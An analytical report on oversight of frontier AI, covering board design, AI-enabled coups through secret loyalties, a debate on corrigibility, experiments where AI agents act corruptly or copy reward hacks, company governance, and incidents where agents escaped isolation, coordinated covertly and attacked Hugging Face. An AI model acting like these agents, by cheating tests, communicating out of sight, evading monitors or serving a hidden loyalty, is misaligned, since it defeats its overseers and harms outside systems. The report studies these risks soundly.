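Members with too much to read will probably ask an AI system to summarise the test reports. If they all use the same system, its mistakes become shared errors. The next table assumes honest and able members who sometimes adopt an AI adviser's judgement and otherwise judge independently. The adviser is as accurate as one member, so it approves 30 per cent of dangerous models.

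| How often members adopt the adviser's judgement | Four of five | Two bodies, same adviser | Two bodies, different advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| In a fifth of cases | 8% | 10% | 5% |
| In half of cases | 17% | 17% | 7% |
| Always | 30% | 30% | 9% |

The percentages are again the share of dangerous models approved. Two bodies with the same adviser lose most of the benefit of being separate, even if different people appointed them and no member is corrupt. Giving each body its own adviser preserves much of the protection. This calculation assumes the advisers err independently, but AI systems from different companies may have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

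A much better adviser would change the result. If it approved only 1 per cent of dangerous models, a board that always followed it would do better than four of five honest members judging alone. But the members would then add nothing to its judgement, and might not notice if the adviser began to fail.

Giving a human the final say over an AI system is not enough, because people are often poor at knowing when to rely on it. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) cites research in which people both trusted algorithms too much and ignored good advice from them. The paper also points out that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, whether they can influence a decision as it is made or review it afterwards.

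Laux proposes six principles for institutions that oversee AI: overseers should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and decide collectively, while their institutions should have limited powers, answer to courts and work transparently. These principles go further than Hume's knave principle because they distrust people's ability as well as their motives. Laux derives them from democratic theory and does not test whether they improve decisions. The table suggests that deciding collectively will help less than expected if every member consults the same AI system.

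A more capable AI could weaken several checks at once. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Courts, auditors and voters can check an official independently because each can understand enough of what the official does. If none of them could understand an AI system's reasoning, these checks would fail together, much as cold weather stiffened both of Challenger's rubber rings.

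Rost's argument is about a hypothetical superintelligence with authority over people, and Rost offers no measurements. A board that can't understand its own adviser would have a milder version of the same problem.

### Seizing power without human helpers

Someone who wants to seize a country illegally has usually needed soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to run the government, and enough of the public to keep working. This need for cooperation is a restraint that no constitution had to create. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove it by replacing these people with systems that obey one person.

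Replacing officers with copies of one AI system could make it much easier for a plotter to get enough help. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is about 12 per cent. If they are replaced with 20 copies of an AI system that has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, and the copies all behave alike, the chance that all 20 cooperate is 90 per cent.

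Real officers do not decide independently, and many coups succeed by persuading people that resistance is hopeless. But if the AI system reliably refused illegal orders, no copy of it would help the plotters, and a coup would be harder than with human officers. Much therefore depends on how its makers train it and who can change that training.

Forethought's report describes three ways in which AI could help a small group take power. AI systems in an army or government might openly put one leader's orders above the law. They might instead have a secret loyalty, perhaps to the head of the company that built them, and pass it on to later systems they help design. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into other computers. The table lists some of the proposed safeguards and difficulties that the report acknowledges.

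| Danger | Safeguards | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI that openly obeys one leader | Train it to follow the law; divide control of military systems among several officials | In a crisis, officials may deploy systems in a hurry; the law may be unclear |
| AI with a secret loyalty | Audit models and their training data; use several suppliers; protect the training process even from senior executives | Auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking |
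| Exclusive access to powerful AI | Tell several independent bodies what the models can do; share access with trusted outsiders | Wider access can help terrorists or hostile states |

Relying on one adviser would be especially dangerous if that adviser had a secret loyalty. Suppose a plotter wants a dangerous model approved, and the board's adviser always recommends what the plotter wants. If members follow their adviser in half of cases, four of five would approve the model 52 per cent of the time. Two bodies with different advisers would approve it 16 per cent of the time if only one adviser were disloyal.

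A board might refuse to release a model to the public but let the company keep using it internally. That would prevent misuse by outsiders, but it might leave a few executives with abilities that nobody else has. The board should therefore rule separately on internal use, including who may use the model and who will see the records of its use. For some models, giving access to auditors and several public bodies could be safer than releasing them publicly or leaving access with the company alone.

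Forethought applies this reasoning to proposals for one national AI project. Merging companies into one project could reduce racing and improve security against foreign spies. But it would also remove the rivals best able to examine the leading project's systems, and leave the army dependent on a single supplier. Forethought would avoid such a project unless it were necessary to reduce other risks.

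The authors accept that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup might remove the safeguards first. But they argue that a leader cannot unilaterally rewrite a contract with an AI supplier, and that removing a safeguard would alert other powerful people. They also think many possible plotters are opportunists, who would seize power if it were easy but would not spend years preparing to do so.

The historical part of the argument is stronger than the forecast. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which needed only a few battalions, so coups are common enough to take seriously. But the AI coups in its report are imagined scenarios, and in April 2025 Forethought expected them to require systems far more capable than those of the time. The scenarios show how the familiar restraints could fail, but not how likely that is or how it compares with the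 danger that well-meaning leaders will make a terrible mistake.

### Is abuse of power the main danger?

Users of LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who study AI risk, debated that comparison in 2026. The debate began with a post about *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (Davis, 2026) argues that the document should put more emphasis on corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct or retrain it.

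Davis worries that an AI may agree with people about what is good in familiar situations but be wrong in unfamiliar ones. Under its constitution, Claude should accept human oversight but may refuse orders it considers wrong, even from Anthropic. Davis would let Claude argue, but does not want it to refuse if the argument fails to persuade people, because they could then lose the chance to correct a mistake in its values.

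Deference protects people from an AI's bad judgement by relying on their own. Davis sets out the case against relying on human judgement, with an example close to Condorcet's jury theorem. If morality consisted of 100 yes-or-no questions and each person got 90 per cent of them right, almost nobody would answer all 100 correctly. But if people made different mistakes, the majority answer to each question would usually be right, and an AI that learned from many people might judge better than any one of them.

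Even a committee of five would average about 99 right answers in this example, and would get all 100 right 42 per cent of the time. But this result depends on people making different moral mistakes. If everyone in a society accepts slavery, consulting more of its members will not reveal the error, and an AI trained on their writing may learn it too.

One commenter on the post argued that the greater danger is power itself. Powerful people still need others as workers and soldiers, but once AI does that work, everyone else will depend on the charity of the powerful. The commenter expected some rulers to be generous and others to enjoy dominating people, and therefore thought that AI that always obeys its owners would be worse than AI with good values of its own. A fairly equal distribution of power among people seemed best to this commenter.

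Another commenter thought this put too much weight on the idea that power corrupts. People also lack strategic competence, the ability to foresee how their choices will interact with everyone else's, and they can develop frightening moral views even in ordinary circumstances. Spreading power more widely would not necessarily help with either problem. A small group in control might be somewhat more rational than the public, less vulnerable to mass manipulation by AI, and better able to agree not to race. The commenter was uncertain which arrangement would be best.

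The first commenter replied that AI could mislead its users under any of these arrangements, so the concentration of power was still a reason to prefer some of them to others. This is a good reply if the risk of bad judgement is equal across the arrangements, but the two sides disagreed about that and neither offered measurements.

In this report's terms, strategic incompetence is a kind of incompetence, but bad moral judgement is harder to classify. A leader who sincerely pursues a terrible ideal is not corrupt unless the office was meant to serve a different purpose. The leader might have made an honest error, but one that more information about AI would not correct.

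The two commenters' diagnoses point to different designs. Someone who mainly fears abuse will want several appointers, limits on what any one person can command, and AI that refuses illegal orders, but these measures wouldn't teach the members to judge an AI model. Someone who mainly fears incompetence might accept a smaller, more capable group, but fewer people could stop its members if they turned out to be selfish. Their mistakes would also affect everybody, as in Sah's comparison of one leader with five.

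AI might shift the balance between these dangers. A good AI adviser can make an ignorant leader more competent, but it can't be relied on to make a selfish one kinder, and Bentham's warning about able officials with bad motives would then apply to the leader and adviser together. An adviser that flatters its user could make a well-meaning leader more confident without making them wiser. Experiments have begun to test the related question of whether AI systems themselves behave well when they hold office or work together.

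### Corruption in simulated governments

S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, put AI agents in charge of imaginary governments. Each agent played an institution, such as a treasury, parliament or court, with its own goals and powers. Another AI system passed messages between the agents and determined the results of their actions, but introduced no corrupt proposals. The researchers compared a centrally planned state with a powerful executive (labelled "communist"), a mixed economy under an elected parliament ("socialist"), and a federal system with separate branches ("US federal"). They warned that the results are not evidence about real countries.

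A separate AI judge then read the transcripts in short segments and looked for abuses such as bribery, theft and favouritism. The table shows the percentage of simulations in which it found at least one clear case.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
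| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Across all six models, the choice of model makes more difference than the structure of government. The average rate of corruption ranges from 23 to 100 per cent depending on the model, but only from 57 to 74 per cent depending on the government. The choice of model still matters more when the two largest Qwen models are excluded. The researchers conclude instead that the structure of government matters more, except where a model is corrupt almost every time. The results for GPT-5 mini and Claude fit their conclusion.

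The results also don't show that separate branches prevent corruption. Claude was corrupt most often in the federal system, while GPT-5 mini was corrupt most often under central planning. The three governments differed in many ways, including their economies and the number of agents, which ranged from 21 to 28. Governments with more agents may simply have had more opportunities for misbehavior.

Each figure in the table comes from only 8 to 12 simulations. Three corrupt simulations in ten, for example, are consistent with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. The judge also made mistakes. On 200 segments that people had checked, 82 per cent of those it flagged were corrupt according to the human majority, and it found 74 per cent of the corrupt ones. S P and Kumaraguru infer that their rates are slightly too low. That may be wrong for whole simulations, because a single false alarm is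 enough to count one as corrupt.

They also report that light safeguards reduced corruption in some settings but didn't reliably prevent severe cases. One such safeguard was a charter that banned bribes and collusion and required agents to disclose conflicts of interest. The paper doesn't report the results of its planned comparisons of individual safeguards, so it offers little guidance on which ones to use. The experiment provides stronger evidence that AI officials can behave corruptly without anyone bribing them than it does that a particular constitution would stop them.

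### How cheating spreads between AI agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments on how AI agents influence one another. There were 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and most of them used a single OpenAI model. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code could not pass it. The instructions forbade them to write code just to satisfy the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

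Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their colleagues' code, which an automatic check marked as accepted or rejected. Once that record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and team members had no example to follow, 33 per cent of them cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated. A careless description of a check can therefore encourage the cheating it is meant to prevent.

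Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. They had seen a method that worked, although usually they could also see that the reviewer had rejected it. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

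Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent warned colleagues about a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, 20 per cent of them cheated, compared with 82 per cent when the same warning followed an accepted cheat. In another test, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 when there was one warning and 2 when there were two.

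Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, let each agent see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they gave warnings.

The effect had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat did cheat more often on a new problem within the same conversation, 70 per cent of the time against 32 per cent for agents that had not seen one. But most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

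Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The agents could not take bribes or abuse an office, so their cheating is only loosely comparable to corruption among officials. It is closer to a lax habit that spreads through a department after a manager lets it pass. The experiments also did not measure how often such a habit would start in ordinary work.

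A board has reason to test its AI staff in groups as well as one at a time. Suppose several agents share notes while checking a model's safety, and the board accepts a report from one that skipped a difficult test. The others may start skipping it too, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. The board could have the agents submit their findings separately before seeing one another's work, and ask for warnings before it accepts any of the reports. This would lose some of the speed that made a team of agents attractive.

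## Which failures do the bodies that now decide about frontier AI guard against?

The decision to release a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) still rests mainly with the company that built it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta differ in whom they have given the power to overrule managers who want to release a model.

| | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust | Meta's board |
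|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The board of OpenAI's charitable foundation | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Shareholders, but Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes |
| What the members can stop | The release of any model | Nothing directly, though they elect directors who can | Any project |
| Who can remove or overrule them | The foundation's board | Anthropic's founders and employees acting together | Zuckerberg |

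### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit company in 2019. In a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, a charity whose board fills its own vacancies. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The foundation held 26 per cent of the shares when the reorganisation took effect, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

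The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions before they agreed not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists Delaware's. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not what shareholders would gain. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the information directors regularly get.

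These conditions mainly guard against corruption, in the sense of using a safety decision to enrich investors. They are weaker than they look because most of the foundation's directors also direct the company, so removing the company's directors for neglecting safety would mostly mean removing themselves. If nobody has left since summer 2026, nine of the foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards. Two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards that July, as Dina reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, says both banks are significant OpenAI customers.

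Shareholders can also dismiss the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). If votes follow the 2025 shareholdings, dismissing a director over the foundation's objection would require the support of about nine-tenths of the other shares.

The foundation has its own financial reason to favour growth, because it will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee. The money would go to the charity, not the committee's members. But the foundation has promised $25 billion for health research and protection against AI risks, and a member who wants to cure diseases might find it easier to believe that a profitable model is safe. This would be an honest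 error of the kind Bentham called interest-begotten prejudice, and banning members from owning shares would not prevent it.

The committee has become more independent and better qualified since OpenAI (2024) set it up. The four directors who first led it included the chief executive, Sam Altman, so he was helping to judge his own proposals, and the committee could only make recommendations. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, now chairs it. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The experiments on group discussion suggest that dissenters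 are most useful when they know something their colleagues don't, as Christiano probably does.

But the members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI has promised the foundation the staff it reasonably needs. Without such staff, even expert members would have to rely largely on summaries by the people whose work they are judging.

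Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance, and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. So the committee can delay releases, but the number of delays is weak evidence of how strict it is. Suppose it had reviewed 20 models, and a strict committee would delay one in five while a lax one would delay one in twenty. Two delays would be only slightly more likely from the lax committee than from the strict one. To judge how strict the committee is, outsiders would need to know why it delayed those two models and what it let through.

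### How OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors once had much more power. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board, which then controlled the whole organisation, dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors and had lost their confidence. As TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains, the directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, so they were free to risk the company's valuation of more than $80 billion.

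Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back as chief executive within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. For example, she said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If Altman kept them uninformed to escape their supervision, this was corruption, even if he made no money from it. If he thought the launch too minor to mention, it was an honest error. The directors would be right to worry in either case, because they could not supervise a launch they did not know about.

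OpenAI's new board gave a different account in March 2024, when it announced the findings of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review found that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had the right to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. They had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond, and did not expect their decision to destabilise the company. On this account the main failing was the directors' judgement. This looks more like incompetence than honest error, since an able board would probably have asked what the staff and Microsoft would do next.

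Both accounts could be true, because a board can have good reasons to dismiss someone and still do it badly. The staff's motives for pressuring the board are also unclear. Many held valuable shares in the company, which gave them a reason to want Altman back, but they could also have believed that the board had made a terrible mistake.

Whoever was right, the directors had a legal power they could not use in practice. They controlled Altman's job, but Microsoft supplied the computers, the staff had the expertise, and both could go elsewhere. Farrant and Paganelli's objection to constitutional rules applies here, since a rule that lets a board dismiss the chief executive works only if enough other people accept the dismissal.

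A law review article, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, proposes that the law require AI start-ups to have a board committee on security and safety. Such a committee could face the same revolt if its only power were to dismiss the chief executive. A power to delay one model is easier to use because it does not force thousands of employees to choose between their directors and their chief executive.

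### Anthropic's trust and founders

During the dispute at OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and customers kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, a spokesperson explained that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a similar crisis was still possible.

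Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets its trustees elect some of the company's directors. The original plan was for that number to increase gradually (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic wants five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of them may have a financial interest in the company, so it can't influence them by offering them shares.

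In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust will elect a majority of the board, while Anthropic's seven founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes for the remaining directors. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust chooses three directors by itself, and the shareholders, led by the founders, choose three more. The trust also nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but it can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

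The trust can therefore count on only three of the board's seven votes. To replace the chief executive, its directors would have to persuade at least one other. Because the trust's formal majority counts as control of the board under the stock exchange's rules, Anthropic doesn't have to have an independent nominating committee. The company has used this exemption to appoint its president, Daniela Amodei, to the committee. She is a founder and the chief executive's sister.

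This arrangement protects well against pressure from investors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the public can buy only one of the five classes of shares, so public investors can own a large part of the company without controlling it. Anthropic also warns them that it may give up profitable opportunities for its mission.

The arrangement is weaker against the founders. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast their 50.1 per cent of the votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An academic paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, before the full filing, had similarly warned that a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement. The founders have promised to give away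 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens one motive for corruption. But they could still want to keep power, and they still have a reason to want the company to grow, because they would then have more to give away.

Anthropic's trustees are distinguished, but few specialise in AI. In October 2026 they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist, with one seat empty, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be enough for choosing directors, which takes judgement about people. But the board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The chief executive knows a great deal about approving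 products that can kill people, but neither member is an AI researcher, so they need someone else to tell them whether a test of a model was sound.

The trust is also slow to correct an honest mistake. Trustees who disagree with a release can replace directors afterwards, while OpenAI's committee can stop the release. If most of the founders leave and their special share disappears, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. This would slow a hostile takeover, but it could equally slow the replacement of a board that had gone wrong.

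### Meta and control by one founder

Meta has no comparable trust or charity. Zuckerberg's shares carry extra votes that give him a majority, so he can choose the whole board. The directors could legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traces part of Anthropic's design to this kind of arrangement.

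Control by a founder protects a company from impatient investors, but also protects the founder from investors who have noticed a real problem. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. The settlement doesn't show whether Meta's managers misjudged the risk or understood it and put growth first. Meta's board would have found it hard to correct either failure, because one person can replace its directors.

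Meta's results therefore depend heavily on one person's ability and motives, as in Sah's comparison of a single leader with five. Anthropic spreads the same kind of power among seven founders. This should help if they judge independently, but they all worked at OpenAI and have run Anthropic together since 2021, so they probably share many assumptions.

### Attorneys general, laws and government testers

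In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) takes three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Somebody must be able to see what a decision-maker does, make them justify it before a competent body, and impose consequences. Rost thinks the US Food and Drug Administration meets all three for medical devices that use AI, because it reviews the devices before sale, holds public hearings of expert committees, and can withdraw a device. Rost's ratings are one person's judgement, and the agency has had an easier task, since it had not authorised any device that used generative AI. No American body clearly meets all three conditions for frontier models.

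The attorneys general of Delaware and California come closest with OpenAI. The company's senior executives must meet them at least quarterly, and the attorneys general can go to court if the foundation's directors let a dangerous release through for commercial reasons. But they have this power because a charity controls OpenAI, so it does not extend to Anthropic or Meta. It also works better against corruption than misjudgement, because a state lawyer can recognise a conflict of interest without help but needs experts to judge whether a safety test was adequate.

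California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework that May, partly to comply. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. In the older one, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. The older framework also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, while the new one mostly covers models it has released to others. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the new framework, and fines of this kind give companies a reason to promise less.

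The fine is at most $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Damage to its reputation may deter a company more than the fine.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A break-in that hurts nobody might count only if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed an increased risk of catastrophe. Companies must separately report to the state on the risks from internal use, but these reports summarize assessments that the companies write themselves.

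The same law protects some whistleblowers. It covers employees who manage serious safety risks. Their company may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger to the authorities, and large companies must let them report anonymously inside the firm. This is one of the few protections that can work against dishonest managers, because it lets employees tell outsiders what the managers want to hide. It helps less with honest error, because employees cannot report a danger they have not noticed. It may also not cover an engineer in another department who sees something alarming.

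New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. As of early December 2026, it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Government testers can supply skills that a company's directors lack, and their separate methods may catch errors that everyone in the company shares. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute both test frontier models. The American centre belongs to an agency that sets technical standards and has no general power to ban a product, so its findings matter only if somebody else acts on them. Rost also notes that recent models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. The same model could therefore mislead two teams of testers, which would make them less independent of each other than they seem.

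The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October 2026 President Donald Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The announcement alone does not give the task force the legal power to stop a release. An intelligence chief may be well placed to learn about foreign threats and stolen models. But the government also buys a lot of AI, and a task force that answers to the president is a poor check on a president who wants to misuse AI.

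### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the hardest test so far of OpenAI's oversight. Not For Private Gain has assembled a timeline, mostly from what OpenAI and its researchers disclosed. On 12 May, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began using an improvised message board. A team noticed that month but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents found another way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

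Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI knowingly went ahead without the necessary safeguards. The timeline supports the first claim better than the second. The failure to understand the message board in May could have been an honest error about something new. By 7 July, surprise was a weaker excuse, since the staff had already connected the activity with the tests and seen a server crash. Even so, the engineers may have misjudged these warnings and sincerely believed the repair was enough.

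Evidence about what people knew and wanted could show which of the three failures occurred. If engineers had asked for the monitors but lacked the staff or computing power to run them, that would point to incompetence, in the sense of lacking the means. If a manager had written that the danger was real but the tests must continue to meet a launch date, that would point to corruption, because OpenAI's directors must put the mission first on safety. If the staff had carefully considered an escape and had good reason to think it impossible, honest error would be the best explanation. The lawsuit may reveal such evidence.

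OpenAI's critics also mention the departure of its head of safety systems. That was announced days before the attack, and people leave jobs for many reasons, so it does not settle the matter. An employee's remark that "related incidents have been happening for a while" is more informative, since it suggests that somebody could have seen a pattern. But we can't tell from the remark whether anyone with the power to stop the tests had seen it.

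### Anthropic's misconfigured tests and training delay

Anthropic reported failures of its own in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes four cases where its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

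The models' behaviour is a separate question from the human failure. Accidentally connecting a test to the internet looks like an honest error if it happened once despite sensible precautions. Four incidents look worse, but a single wrong setting could cause several before anyone noticed. If staff had repeated the mistake after discovering the first break-in, incompetence would be more likely. Anthropic's decision to disclose the incidents counts a little against deliberate wrongdoing, but the company was also assessing its own conduct.

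In November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to reduce risk. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He gave improvements to security and alignment as the reason, and said that no incident had prompted it. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down by itself.

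The delay shows that a company can slow down for safety while it prepares to sell shares, but not why Anthropic did so. Amodei may have been concerned about the risks, wanted to reassure regulators and customers, or both. We also cannot tell whether the decision was right. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because other work continues. The six weeks could still be valuable if Anthropic uses them to fix a security flaw that would otherwise have ended up in the new model.

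Amodei also announced the delay as chief executive, and no check imposed it on him. He could presumably shorten it without asking the trust, whose only power is to choose directors. The decision is therefore much stronger evidence about Anthropic's present leaders than about what the company would do under worse ones.

### The gaps that recur

The formal powers to stop a model mostly apply to its release, but the break-ins all happened during testing. OpenAI's committee can review how the company develops models and require safeguards, but its clearest power is to halt a release, and no release was imminent when the agents reached Hugging Face. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier warnings. If the committee also had to approve dangerous tests, it would need to meet more often and would probably need to employ people who can watch the tests while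 they run.

Overseers also depend on companies for information that the companies may not have. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack, and realised it only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. A rule that the chair must receive everything the company's directors receive would not have helped that week, because it guards against managers hiding what they know. An independent monitoring team would also guard against managers not knowing about a problem.

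Few people have enough expertise to oversee frontier AI. Christiano, for example, has led a research team at OpenAI, served as one of Anthropic's trustees, tested models for the US government and joined OpenAI's safety committee. He still advises the government's testing centre but will take no part in its model evaluations or in any matter there involving OpenAI. This is a sensible guard against a conflict of interest, but the centre loses one of its best-qualified testers. It also doesn't remove the risk that people who have worked together for years will make the same mistakes, even when they sit on separate bodies.

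All these arrangements protect better against investors than against the people who run the companies. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' profits when they decide about safety, and Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't outvote its founders. Neither rule would stop an executive from using an unreleased model to gain political power, and a loyal majority on the board could allow it. At Meta, Zuckerberg could appoint such a majority himself.
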